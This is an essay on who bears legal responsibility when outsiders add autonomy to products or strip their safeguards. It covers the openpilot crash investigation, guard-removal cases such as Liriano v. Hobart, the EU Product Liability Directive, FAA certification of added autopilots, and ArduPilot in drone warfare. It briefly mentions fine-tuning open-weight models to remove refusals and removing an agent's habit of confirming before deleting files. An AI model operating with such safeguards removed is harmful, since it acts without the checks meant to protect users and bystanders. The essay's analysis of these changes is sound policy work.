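# Who is responsible when outsiders add autonomy to a product or remove its safeguards

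## The parties, the kinds of modification and the legal tools

People often change a product after its maker has sold it. Some changes add autonomy, such as a kit that steers an ordinary car or a program that lets a chatbot run commands on a computer. Others remove a safeguard, such as the metal guard on a factory machine or an AI model's trained refusal to help with crimes. When somebody gets hurt, a court or regulator has to decide how to divide responsibility among the company that made the product, whoever altered it and the person using it. Product law developed around makers and buyers, and it deals unevenly with third parties who modify products.

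A crash in Louisiana involved most of these parties. On 1 February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit a parked, empty police car, killing two passengers in the Toyota's back seat, according to Louisiana State Police's *Two Killed in Ascension Parish Crash on Interstate 10* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, found what appears to be the same crash in federal data. The Toyota had an add-on driver-assistance device from the company comma.ai, and comma reported that the device seemed to be running a third party's version of the software. Responsibility could therefore fall on Toyota, comma, the third party that altered the software or the driver. Police arrested the driver in August on two counts of vehicular homicide, and he is accused of driving on MDMA, according to WBRZ's *Washington man accused of driving high on MDMA during fatal Ascension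 Parish* (2026). It remains unclear whether the software was steering at the time.

### The chain of parties

Up to six parties can be involved when a modified product injures someone. The original maker designed the product and released it first. A modifier is anyone other than the maker who changes what the released product can do. A dealer who loads the maker's own update is acting for the maker and does not count as a modifier. A distributor sells the modifier's kit, or a hosting platform offers the file for download, possibly without having looked at it. An installer puts the change into a particular car, pump or computer, and the user operates the result. The injured bystander had no say in the change. Passengers can also be bystanders in this sense if they had no say in what software the car runs.

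One company can hold different roles towards different products. Comma is a modifier of the Toyota and the original maker of openpilot, the open-source driving program on its devices. Anyone who publishes a fork of openpilot (a separately maintained version) is a modifier of comma's product. TechCrunch reported that the fork in the Louisiana crash was FrogPilot, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026).

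One person can also fill more than one role. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an analysis from the Chinese motor trade press, describes comma's installation guide, in which the owner removes the trim near the mirror, unplugs the factory camera, connects a cable made for that model of car and sticks the device to the windscreen. Comma estimates that this takes about 15 minutes. The installer and user are therefore usually the same person, with no professional involved who might have refused the job.

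### Autonomy, in cars and in AI models

Autonomy here means how much a system does without a human deciding each step. The NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, describes partial driving automation as a system that steers and controls speed while the driver does the rest of the driving, including watching for hazards and for failures of the automation itself. Engineers call this Level 2. A Level 2 car already has a fair amount of autonomy by the definition above, because it makes many small steering corrections that nobody approves individually.

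Legal responsibility does not automatically follow. In a text that the Center for Auto Safety reproduces, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, wrote of Level 2 that the driver "remains fully responsible at all times". This rule is clear but perhaps optimistic, because Comma advertises software that can drive for hours without intervention, and 汽车商业评论 argues that drivers' trust in such a system grows faster than their understanding of its limits.

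An AI model's autonomy often comes from outside the model. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, without changing its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, usually with a tiny fraction of the original computation. An open-weight model is one whose parameters are public, so anyone can download, run and alter it.

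### Three kinds of change

| Change | Physical example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Adding autonomy the product never had | A home-built controller that reads a glucose sensor and sets the dose on an ordinary insulin pump | A scaffold that turns a question-answering model into an agent that writes and runs code |
| Unlocking autonomy that the maker built in but disabled | A plug-in device that switches on driver-assistance software the carmaker has locked | A patch that switches on a coding assistant's dormant mode for running commands unattended |
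| Removing a safeguard | Taking the guard off a meat grinder | Fine-tuning an open-weight model until it stops refusing harmful requests |

The distinction matters mainly for what it implies about the original maker's knowledge. A maker who locks a function wrote that function, probably tested it, and had some reason to lock it. A maker who fits a guard has thought about the injury it prevents. But when outsiders add an ability to a product, its maker may never have considered that ability, and it seems harsh to blame the maker for not designing around it.

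Products do not always fit a single row. Whether Comma's device adds autonomy or replaces a poor version with a better one depends on the car. The device uses the car's existing sensors, controllers and motors, and many compatible cars must have factory-fitted power steering and adaptive cruise control. On some cars openpilot controls both steering and speed, while on others it only keeps the car centred in its lane and the factory system does the following and braking.

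One change can also be two of these kinds at once. Suppose that a fork of openpilot switched off the camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road. This would remove a safeguard and also increase the car's autonomy, because the car would carry on for longer with no human supervising it. Similarly, if an AI agent's maker trained it to ask before deleting files, fine-tuning that habit away would remove a safeguard and let the agent decide on deletions itself. This combination is probably the most worrying, because many safeguards on autonomous systems work by asking or forcing a person to pay attention.

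### Five legal tools

The legal tool that applies earliest is approval before use. In the United States, aircraft and many medical devices need a regulator's permission before anyone may sell or operate them, so the applicant must produce evidence before anyone is hurt. Approval covers only people who apply, and someone who alters a single unit at home may never do so. American cars do not go through approval. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and those standards contain little that applies to Level 2 systems. In 2026 the NTSB, which can recommend rules but not make them, found insufficient federal oversight of partial automation and an overall lack of federal guidelines for Level 2. Its findings arose from crashes of Fords with the factory-installed system, and add-on kits are unlikely to be more tightly controlled.

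Recalls happen after sale and are aimed at manufacturers. NHTSA's defects office collects complaints, crash reports and petitions, and opens a preliminary evaluation if they look serious. It can upgrade that to an engineering analysis, as it did when investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. The process can end with or without a recall.

The word "manufacturer" covers more than carmakers. In an inquiry into crashes in Dallas and Austin, NHTSA lists Avride, which makes the automated driving system, as the manufacturer. In November 2026 NHTSA began to review a petition for the recall of an ignition interlock, an add-on that makes a driver pass a breath test; the petitioner alleges that it distracts drivers and stalls engines. Comma can be treated as a manufacturer in the same way. The evaluation that NHTSA opened on 21 September 2026 covers an estimated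 30,000 comma devices as well as openpilot, and Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026) quotes the agency as aiming to evaluate both the system's performance and its safeguards. *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* (Castillo, 2026) notes that the agency also wants to know whether the drivers were running modified forks. If they were, a recall would be difficult, because it presupposes a manufacturer that can notify owners and supply a remedy. A volunteer who published code online has no list of owners, and whether the volunteer has any legal duty has not yet been tested.

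A recall does not always work, even when the maker controls every unit of a product. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled its software because cars might pass stopped school buses. The update had reached every affected vehicle by 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after that date, and the agency has opened a second inquiry into the remedy. Similarly, Fortune (2024) describes how NHTSA pressed Tesla into a recall to strengthen a weak check on drivers' attention, then within weeks began investigating whether the recall was working.

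After the harm, an injured person or the family of someone killed can seek compensation under product liability (which can make a maker pay for a defective product even without carelessness) or negligence. In principle they can sue anyone in the chain, but they have to identify the defendant, connect that defendant's conduct to the injury and hope that the defendant can pay. Software forks make that connection hard to establish. According to 汽车商业评论, responsibility may lie with the modifier if the fault is in a function that the fork added, but it may lie with comma if the fault is in the perception model, planning code or safety modules that the fork inherited. The car's own cruise control may also have been doing the braking.

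A ban on tampering makes it illegal to remove a certain part, break a certain lock, or sell the means of doing so. The state can act as soon as someone does any of these, without waiting for an injury or proving a defect. US law protects emission controls on engines this way. Such a ban can reach modifiers, sellers and installers, whom approval and recall tend to miss. But the legislature must first decide which parts or locks to protect, and the ban is much easier to enforce against a company that sells ten thousand kits than against an owner working in a garage.

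Makers can also control modification privately, through contract and licence terms. A maker can allow modification on conditions, and comma does something like this with forks. According to 汽车商业评论, comma requires that developers not disable or weaken driver monitoring or remove the limits on abnormal control commands, and a fork that alters certain safety code must keep the associated tests and pass them. The same analysis notes that publishing a rule does not mean every device follows it. Such terms can bind a modifier from the day of download, before there is any product to recall. But they bind only people who accepted them, the maker has to notice a breach and care about it, and a bystander usually cannot enforce them.

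Criminal law applies alongside all five. The Louisiana driver now faces a criminal case. Criminal law fits the user best, because the user's conduct on the night is easier to describe to a jury than a stranger's edit to a code base.

### Four questions for each case

Courts and regulators have long expected makers to consider how people will actually use a product, so it matters who could foresee a change. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse of the system played an apparent role", Quartz reported. Modification by outsiders is a step beyond misuse by a buyer, though sometimes only a small one. Comma permits custom software and writes rules for it, so it plainly foresaw forks. Toyota's position is less obvious, but openpilot apparently supports more than 325 models from 27 brands, by Carscoops'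 count, and a large carmaker would find it hard to claim in 2026 that it didn't know about such modifications.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party who could prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider", and argued that there is a good case for making that party bear the cost of accidents, whoever was morally at fault. Small technical details can change which party that is. If a driver falls asleep while openpilot is controlling the car's speed, comma may be able to make the car slow down. If openpilot is only steering, comma may have no better option than to warn the driver or withdraw the steering, and withdrawing it at motorway speed could be worse than doing nothing. In that second case, the party better placed to prevent the harm may be the carmaker, whose cruise control is still holding the speed, or the driver.

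The people who modify a product can be hard to find, and so can the evidence. The federal duty to report crashes of automated vehicles falls on "identified manufacturers and operators" (NHTSA, 2026), and an anonymous developer who publishes a fork is unlikely to be among them. Two comma devices that look identical may run entirely different programs, and the NTSB lists the lack of federal requirements for data recording among the failings of the present system. In the public data, Lambert could trace four of the five crashes that prompted the comma investigation.

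Modifications differ in how easily they can be undone, and undoing a change in one unit is different from undoing it everywhere. An owner can bolt a guard back on or unplug a device from a windscreen in minutes. A company that controls its own software can update a whole fleet, although, as with Waymo, the update may not cure the problem. A fork that thousands of strangers have copied is harder to withdraw. Once somebody has removed an open-weight model's refusals and posted the result, withdrawing it may be impossible, because every copy already on a private computer will keep working even if the original maker publishes a safer version the next day.

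## A meat grinder without its guard: product liability for altered products

Many American cases on altered products come from factories and shops where employers removed or bypassed the guards on machines. *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* is one of the best known. In September 1993, 17-year-old Luis Liriano was feeding meat into a grinder at the Super Associated grocery store. Someone had removed the grinder's safety guard, and the "worm", the turning screw that grinds the meat, caught his right hand. He lost the hand and his lower forearm. Calabresi (1998) set out these facts for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. Before becoming a judge, Guido Calabresi had written about the cheapest cost avoider.

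Hobart sold Liriano's grinder in 1961 with a guard that kept hands away from the worm, but with no warning against running it unguarded. It later learned that a significant number of buyers were removing the guards, and in 1962 it began putting warnings about this on its grinders. *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (Bowbeer and Killoran, 1999), a critical article by a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M and a lawyer in private practice, adds details from the parties' briefs. An A&P supermarket bought the grinder new, and Super acquired it many years later with the guard still on. The guard, held in place by three rivets, had lasted more than 30 years when Super removed it a few weeks before the accident. The briefs don't include the reason.

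Liriano sued Hobart. New York's workers' compensation system generally stops employees from suing their own employers, but Hobart brought Super into the case to share the cost. The trial judge, Shira Scheindlin, dismissed every claim except failure to warn. The jury found for Liriano on that claim and assigned 5% of the responsibility to Hobart and 95% to Super. After a partial retrial about Liriano's own conduct, the jury assigned him one-third of the responsibility. If the original split applies to the remaining two-thirds, Super bears about 63% of the loss and Hobart about 3%.

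### The hole in the safety gate

An earlier New York case was a precedent against Liriano's design claim, and the manufacturer in that case had known far more about what its customer was doing. Gerald Robinson, also 17, had worked at Plastic Jewel Parts for three weeks when a plastic moulding machine crushed his hand in 1971. The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, had fitted a gate over the moulds, with interlocks that kept the moulds from closing while the gate was open. But Plastic Jewel moulded beads directly onto a continuous nylon cord, and the string of beads couldn't pass through a closed gate, so the company cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window. Robinson's hand somehow went through the hole.

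Reed-Prentice's representatives had seen machines with such holes at the plant before the sale. Plastic Jewel's manager had asked for a gate that suited the work, and Reed-Prentice wrote a letter complaining about the holes and refusing to change its design. Judge Fuchsberg noted in his dissent that this was the fourth machine Reed-Prentice had sold to Plastic Jewel, which had cut the same hole in each of the first three. An expert said that either two-handed controls, for $200, or a vertical gate, for $400 to $500, would have made the $28,000 machine safe for this work.

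The jury put 40% of the liability on Reed-Prentice, but New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, dismissed the case. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co*, Cooke (1980) reasoned that the machine was safe when it was sold and that a manufacturer has no duty to design a product "that is impossible to abuse". Reed-Prentice was not liable even though it could foresee the hole, because the customer had deliberately defeated a safety feature. Cooke feared that any other rule would make manufacturers liable for every injury involving their products.

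The result is hard to reconcile with Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider, because Reed-Prentice understood the machine and could apparently have fixed the problem for less than 1% of the price. But Plastic Jewel could presumably have paid for the controls itself, and it chose to keep production going with a hole in the gate.

### Why a warning claim can survive

Robinson's lawyers had mainly attacked the design of the gate. Lower courts in New York then disagreed about whether the decision also protected a manufacturer that had failed to warn. Calabresi counted at least four possible readings and asked the state's highest court to choose. In August 1998 the New York Court of Appeals, in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, held that a failure-to-warn claim could survive. The resulting rule has four steps:

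1. A manufacturer must design a product that is reasonably safe when it leaves the factory, both for its intended use and for unintended uses that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee.
2. If someone else later makes a substantial alteration that destroys a key safety feature, and the alteration causes an injury, the victim cannot win on a claim that the original design was defective. This holds even if the manufacturer could foresee the alteration.
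3. The manufacturer also has a duty to warn of dangers that it knows about or should know about, including dangers from foreseeable misuse. The duty can continue after the sale, as reports of accidents come in.
4. Using a machine after someone has removed its guard can be a foreseeable misuse. The missing guard may therefore defeat the design claim and leave the warning claim standing.

The court thought the arguments against a duty to design for later alterations were weaker against a duty to warn about them. No manufacturer can build a machine that a determined owner can't defeat, but a warning label costs little. Law Journal Newsletters' *Recovering Under the Theory of Failure to Issue Post-Sale Warnings* (2004) explains that a manufacturer is also well placed to learn how customers adapt its products. The manufacturer hears from many shops, while a single shop may know only that its own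 guard is off.

The design defence also has exceptions. In a 1986 case about a forklift with an easily removable overhead guard, the Court of Appeals allowed a design claim where the manufacturer purposely made the product usable without its guard. That argument is difficult to make about Liriano's grinder because three rivets held its guard in place. It would be easier to make about a product whose safety feature has an off switch.

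A safeguard can also be badly designed. *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (Abdus-Salaam, 2014) concerned a tractor-driven post-hole digger whose plastic shield kept breaking. Its owner, a grape farmer, eventually removed the broken shield and didn't replace it, although a new one cost $40 and took at most half an hour to fit. He lent the digger to a friend, and its exposed driveline caught the jacket of the friend's 16-year-old stepdaughter and tore off her arm. The manufacturer's engineers had known that the shield could hit the ground, but they never tested how many such impacts it could withstand. A jury awarded over $8.8 million and put 35% of the liability on the distributor, 30% on the manufacturer, 30% on the farmer and the rest on the stepfather and the dealer. The Court of Appeals upheld the result. The design claim succeeded even though the digger carried several warnings against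 using it without its shields and the trial court had dismissed the warning claim.

### The objection from careful manufacturers

The Court of Appeals left the federal judges to decide whether Liriano's warning claim should have gone to a jury. Hobart argued that everyone knows a meat grinder is dangerous. Calabresi (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation*, called the question close and answered with an example about road signs. A driver can see that a road is steep, so a sign about the slope adds little, but a sign pointing to a flatter road gives the driver a reason to take it. Likewise, a worker might know that a grinder can take off a hand but not know that guards exist or that the machine should always have one.

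Hobart also pointed out that Liriano had offered no evidence that a warning would have changed anything. Calabresi replied that failing to warn is negligent because it tends to cause injuries like this one. Once Liriano had shown the negligence and the injury, Hobart had to produce evidence that the missing warning hadn't caused the injury. Calabresi relied on a 1920 case about a buggy driven after dark without lights, in which the collision itself was enough to suggest that the missing lights had contributed.

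This is probably the weakest part of the decision. Bowbeer and Killoran object that Liriano couldn't read English, and that the grinder had already lost another label, which told users to push the meat in with a stick. Headlights also prevent collisions more reliably than a sticker prevents workplace accidents. A warning might still have reached Liriano through a colleague or persuaded Super to leave the guard on, but the court presumed this rather than relying on evidence.

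Judge Jon Newman agreed with the result and wrote separately to address the objection that the rule punishes careful manufacturers. Suppose one company sells a grinder with no guard, and another fits a guard that the buyer later removes. The first company might escape a warning claim because the danger is obvious, while the second could be liable for failing to mention the guard. A manufacturer that thinks only about lawsuits might then choose not to fit guards.

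Newman thought it extremely doubtful that manufacturers would leave guards off for this reason. Some don't want their machines to cut off people's hands, and a manufacturer that fits a guard can avoid the liability cheaply by adding a notice. Leaving the guard off would also be risky, because the victim might then bring a design claim that would have failed if the owner had altered the machine. The objection also exaggerates how much a careful manufacturer pays, at least in this case, where the jury originally assigned 95% of the responsibility to the employer.

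Later decisions suggest that Newman was largely right about how narrow the liability is. In *Barnes v. Pine Tree Machinery* (1999), the New York Appellate Division upheld the dismissal of a claim about a wire-stripping machine whose label warned against using it without a guard. The Appellate Division also distinguished *Liriano* in *Scardefield v. Telsmith, Inc* (1999), partly because Hobart had known that users were routinely removing its guards. In 2024, the Second Circuit rejected both design and warning claims from a butcher's apprentice who lost an arm in a grinder that his co-workers had altered, according to Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* (2024).

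Newman's reply works less well for products already in use. Hobart could label every new grinder for very little, but finding the second or third owner of a grinder from 1961 would cost much more. The 1998 *Restatement* on product liability, published by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that writes influential summaries of US law, sets out a test for when a seller has a duty to warn after sale. The duty depends on whether the seller can identify the people at risk, whether they are likely to be unaware of the danger, whether a warning can reach them in a usable form, and whether the risk justifies the burden of giving one. Vehicle recall law can require a remedy as well as a notice.

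### Suppliers of parts

A finished product often contains parts from companies that had no say in its design, and the component-parts doctrine limits these suppliers' liability. Under the *Restatement*, a supplier is liable for harm caused by a defect in the part itself. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the finished product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Otherwise, the supplier is generally not liable for harm caused by the finished product.

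A company that sells ordinary electric motors is liable if a motor bursts into flames because of bad wiring. The company usually isn't liable if a customer puts a sound motor into a grinder with no guard, because it would otherwise have to become an expert on every machine that might contain a motor. But it loses this protection if its engineers helped design the unguarded grinder, since they had a chance to notice the problem. Knowing what the customer plans to build is usually not enough to make the company liable.

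Suppliers of safety parts can also rely on the rules about alteration. In *Frey v. Rockford Safety Equipment Co* (1989), the owner of a punch press had installed a switch that let it run without its barrier. The New York Appellate Division dismissed claims against the manufacturers of two safety components, neither of which knew about the switch. The court thought the alteration defeated both the design claim and the warning claim. Since *Liriano*, an alteration that defeats a design claim no longer automatically defeats a warning claim, but a supplier that didn't know about the switch could still argue that it had no reason to warn about it.

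### The EU Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the EU's 1985 product liability directive, includes a specific rule for people who modify products. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the older rules continue to apply to earlier products. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Courts can sometimes presume a defect or causation, for example when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence despite a court order.

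Software, including AI systems, is a product under the Directive, whether it comes inside a device, as a download or over the internet. Source code by itself is not a product, because the legislators regarded it as information.

The definition of a substantial modification starts from product safety law. If the safety rules for a type of product already fix a threshold, that threshold applies. (The EU AI Act has its own test for who becomes the provider of a modified model.) Where no threshold exists, a change is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

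- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing hazard or increases the level of risk.

Foreseeing an alteration therefore has different legal effects in New York and the EU. A New York manufacturer that foresees an alteration may owe a warning about it. Under the EU's general test, a change that the manufacturer covered in its risk assessment is not substantial, so the person who makes the change does not become a manufacturer by that route.

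Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. That could be harsh on a workshop that altered one part of a complicated machine, so modifiers escape liability if they prove that the defect lay in a part the modification did not affect. For example, a workshop that replaces a machine's controls need not pay for a fire in the original motor, unless the new controls overloaded it.

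The original manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from a substantial modification within its control, which includes changes by others that it authorised or consented to. A manufacturer does not consent to a change merely by making it technically possible. Comma's defence is less certain because it permits forks on written conditions.

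The Directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who posts code in a public repository is normally exempt. If a company builds that code into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the resulting defects. Charging for the software can make the activity commercial, and so can taking users' personal data for purposes beyond the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

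The exemption matters for open-weight AI models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, lists product liability for deployers of modified models as one response to people who remove a model's safeguards. That response is probably too broad. A company that sells a substantially modified model may well count as its manufacturer, but someone who alters one for private use does not, and a volunteer who gives one away may be exempt.

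Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the Directive into national law. If a state misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot enforce the Directive against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for the delay. A claimant therefore needs to check whether the country has passed its statute, as well as whether the product went on sale after the deadline.

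### One retrofit under both systems

In a hypothetical case, a commercial dough mixer has an interlock that stops the motor when someone opens the lid. A small firm sells a plug that bypasses the interlock so bakers can add flour while the mixer is turning. A bakery buys and installs the plug, and an employee loses two fingers. The manufacturer knew before selling the mixer that such plugs were available but gave no warning about them.

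In New York, the employee's design claim against the mixer's manufacturer would probably fail under *Robinson*, unless the interlock was itself defective or the manufacturer had meant the mixer to run with its lid open. The warning claim is more promising, because the manufacturer knew about the plugs. The manufacturer could answer that reaching into a turning mixer is obviously dangerous. The employee would reply, as Liriano did, that a notice could have explained that the mixer was supposed to stop when the lid was opened.

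The retrofit firm cannot use the *Robinson* defence, because nobody altered its plug. Under the *Restatement* rule quoted in *Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014), anyone in the business of selling products is liable for harm caused by a defective one. The employee would argue that the plug's design was defective because the few minutes it saves cannot justify the danger. The component-parts doctrine is of little help, because the firm designed the plug specifically to defeat this safeguard.

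The answer could change if the seller were not in that business. The New York Court of Appeals' review of its 1998 decisions, titled *1998*, describes a case in which a paper company built a guarding system for its own embossing machine and later sold the machine along with its mill. The court called the company a "casual manufacturer" whose only duty was to warn of known defects that were not obvious. A bakery that made one bypass for its own use and later sold the mixer might be treated similarly.

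Under the EU Directive, the retrofit firm is the manufacturer of the plug, and the employee could claim against it without proving carelessness. Whether the firm is also the manufacturer of the altered mixer depends on who did the work. If the firm bought mixers, fitted the plugs and resold them, and the change counted as substantial, it would be responsible for the whole machine. It would have a defence for the parts it left alone. If it only posted the plug to the bakery, the bakery made the modification. It is less clear that the bakery then becomes a manufacturer, because it altered a mixer already in use and did not sell it.

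The mixer's manufacturer would say that its product was safe when sold. The employee could reply that whether a product is defective depends partly on its labels, instructions and foreseeable use, and that this mixer lacked a necessary warning from the start. That argument would be weaker if the manufacturer had learned about the plugs only after the sale, and the employee might then need to rely on national negligence law.

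Any manufacturer that is liable under the Directive owes the employee full compensation, even if the bakery's conduct contributed to the accident. A court can reduce the award if the employee was also at fault, and the companies can then argue about their shares under national law. A manufacturer in Hobart's position, with 5% of the responsibility, could therefore have to pay the whole award first and then try to recover the others' shares.

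Now suppose the mixer runs on software, and a volunteer publishes a free patch that does the same job as the plug. The Directive would probably not cover the volunteer. The employee could still try a negligence claim under national law, if anyone could find out who wrote the patch.

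## Autopilots added to aircraft and drones

When someone modifies an aircraft that carries people, aviation law mostly ensures that they can be found. In the United States, a company that wants to sell an autopilot for another manufacturer's aeroplane must identify itself, show that the altered aeroplane is safe and accept duties that continue after the sale. But anyone can download a drone autopilot for free without giving a name.

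### The supplemental type certificate

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. An outsider who wants to make a major change to that design needs a supplemental type certificate (STC). According to the FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, an STC approves both the modification and how it affects the original design. That effect matters a lot for an autopilot, because a motor that works perfectly on a bench might be strong enough to overpower the pilot once it is connected to the aeroplane's controls.

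Suppose a small firm has designed an autopilot for an old four-seat aeroplane. The device holds height and heading, and it has a button that levels the wings if the pilot becomes disoriented in cloud. The firm has no connection with the aeroplane's maker, but FAA guidance confirms that people other than the original certificate holder can make major changes under an STC. Following the outline in FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificate Process*, the firm would go through roughly these steps:

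1. **Application.** The firm applies and meets FAA engineers, who need to understand the design. The FAA then draws up a plan for the certification programme.
2. **Certification basis.** The FAA decides which safety requirements apply. The firm must show that the altered aeroplane meets them, as well as any noise or emissions rules that the change affects, as FAA guidance explains.
3. **Evidence and testing.** The firm submits its data and the FAA evaluates the design. For an autopilot, the tests would probably include making it fail on purpose, to see whether a pilot can recover.
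4. **Approval.** If the altered aeroplane meets the requirements, the FAA issues the STC. The holder can then apply for a production certificate, which covers manufacturing.
5. **Written permission.** When the firm lets someone else use its STC to alter an aeroplane, it must give that person written permission in a form acceptable to the FAA. This rule and the one on production are in the federal regulations published by eCFR.
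6. **Continuing duties.** The holder must report certain failures and defects to the FAA and supply instructions for maintaining the modification. Both duties come from Part 21 of the aviation regulations, which govinfo (2021) reproduces. The training company Sassofia (2025) adds that holders must see that operators properly carry out airworthiness directives, the FAA's binding orders to correct a known danger.

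The written permission links a particular installation to a company that is responsible for the design. No such document links a fork of openpilot to a particular Toyota. The continuing duties also help with the problem Hobart faced when its grinders passed to new owners. Aircraft owners have to register their aircraft, so the FAA has a good chance of finding the third owner of an old aeroplane.

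FAA's *Field Approvals & Supplemental Type Certificates (STCs)* describes a "one-only" STC for someone who wants to alter a single aircraft. It covers that aircraft by serial number and doesn't allow the holder to go into production. There is also a "no-hazard" STC for equipment that provides a convenience the safety standards don't require. An autopilot that moves the controls would probably need more scrutiny than a no-hazard STC involves.

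### Automating the Cessna Caravan

Reliable Robotics, a Californian startup, is trying to take a much more ambitious autopilot through the same process. Its system handles taxiing, takeoff, flight and landing for the Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a single-engine turboprop that often carries cargo to small airports. Cessna is the original maker, and Reliable is the modifier.

By late 2026 the FAA had not certified the system. Robert Rose, Reliable's chief executive, expects certification in 18 to 24 months, according to Dina (2026), in *Reliable Robotics raises $115M and tops $1bn for self-flying planes*. That would be between April and October 2028. The certificate would cover a version with a pilot still in the cockpit. Rose estimates that the second stage, moving the pilot to a ground station, is at least three years away.

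The FAA accepted the certification basis for Reliable Robotics' Caravan autonomous flight system in August 2022, according to AIN's *FAA OKs STC Path for Caravan Autonomous Flight System* (2022). In June 2023 it accepted the certification plan. Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics' Certification Plan Formally Approved By FAA* says the plan covers the requirements, how Reliable will show compliance, and the documents it must deliver. A company statement carried by AviationPros said the plan relied on existing regulations and needed no special conditions or exemptions. That November, a modified Caravan flew for about 12 minutes with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised from 50 miles away, Aviation Week reported. By April 2026 the FAA had also accepted the means of compliance, and Reliable was working through the evidence it had promised, according to a company announcement on VCAOnline.

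If Rose's estimate holds, Reliable will receive its certificate about six years after the FAA accepted the certification basis. Reliable was still developing the product for much of that time, so the six years cannot all be attributed to regulation. The first flight with nobody aboard came 15 months into that period. The more than $380 million in equity that Reliable has raised cannot be treated as the cost of certification either, because the company is also developing its own collision-avoidance radar and runs a cargo airline with six Caravans.

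The FAA has also made an exception to approval before use. In March 2026, it selected Reliable and the City of Albuquerque for a pilot programme (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Visits Reliable Robotics*, 2026). The three-year programme allows commercial services such as regional cargo before certification (Daleo, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*, 2026). The FAA wants operating data from the programme so that it can write certification standards.

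Reliable flew a demonstration at Albuquerque in mid-October. Ryan (2026), in *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*, noted that the FAA did not say whether a safety pilot was aboard, so the flight is weak evidence of how well the system works without one. Reliable plans to fly cargo to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado. This arrangement is looser than certification but very different from selling a kit to the public, because the FAA knows which company is flying and can end the arrangement.

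Like Reliable, Joby is an outsider working on the Caravan, though it is better known for developing electric air taxis. In September 2026 it flew a Caravan 3,199 miles across the United States without the safety pilot touching the controls, according to *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026). The prospect of certification evidently doesn't deter every competitor, although Joby has far more money than the small firm with the wing-levelling button.

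### Two open-source autopilots for drones

Most multirotor drones need a computer just to stay level. The pilot indicates where the drone should go, and a flight controller makes small changes in motor speed to take it there, as *The Foundation Behind PX4 Autopilot* explains. A basic controller leaves navigation to the pilot.

ArduPilot and PX4 are open-source programs that can take over the navigation too. The user marks a route on a map and sends it to the drone. The program repeatedly estimates the drone's position and steers towards the next point on the route until the mission is over. The person holding the controls becomes a supervisor and may have nothing to do between take-off and landing. In the first section's terms, this adds autonomy that the machine never had.

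ArduPilot also works on aeroplanes, helicopters, ground vehicles and submarines. Volunteers and paid developers maintain it. The Dronecode Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, hosts PX4 and holds its trademarks. No single company controls PX4's development.

ArduPilot uses the GPLv3 licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code under the same terms. PX4 uses the BSD 3-Clause licence, which lets a company put the code in a closed-source product as long as it keeps the copyright notice and licence text. Neither licence forbids military use. According to PX4's documentation, the software runs on millions of vehicles, and its uses include defence, commercial work and research.

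### What the maintainers did about weapons

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked five airbases deep inside Russia with small drones. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports damaged and destroyed aircraft at four of the bases. The strike on the fifth failed because the munitions exploded on the way. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* puts the loss at a third of Russia's strategic long-range bombers.

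The drones in Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web used ArduPilot. Roth (2025), in *Ukraine used open source software to carry out its drone strikes*, reports that footage released by the SBU shows the software, and Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) describes ArduPilot as the basis of the drones' navigation. ArduPilot's co-creators were astonished. Chris Anderson recalled launching the project from his basement 18 years earlier, and Jason Short wrote, "I just wanted to make flying robots."

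Seven years before the attack, ArduPilot (2018) adopted a code of conduct that commits developers not to knowingly support weaponisation. The code also includes a warning that the software is not certified for controlling human lives, including in crewed aircraft, and a rule against knowingly assisting with such projects. The project has since extended both rules to AI coding assistants, in guidelines reproduced on cocalc.com.

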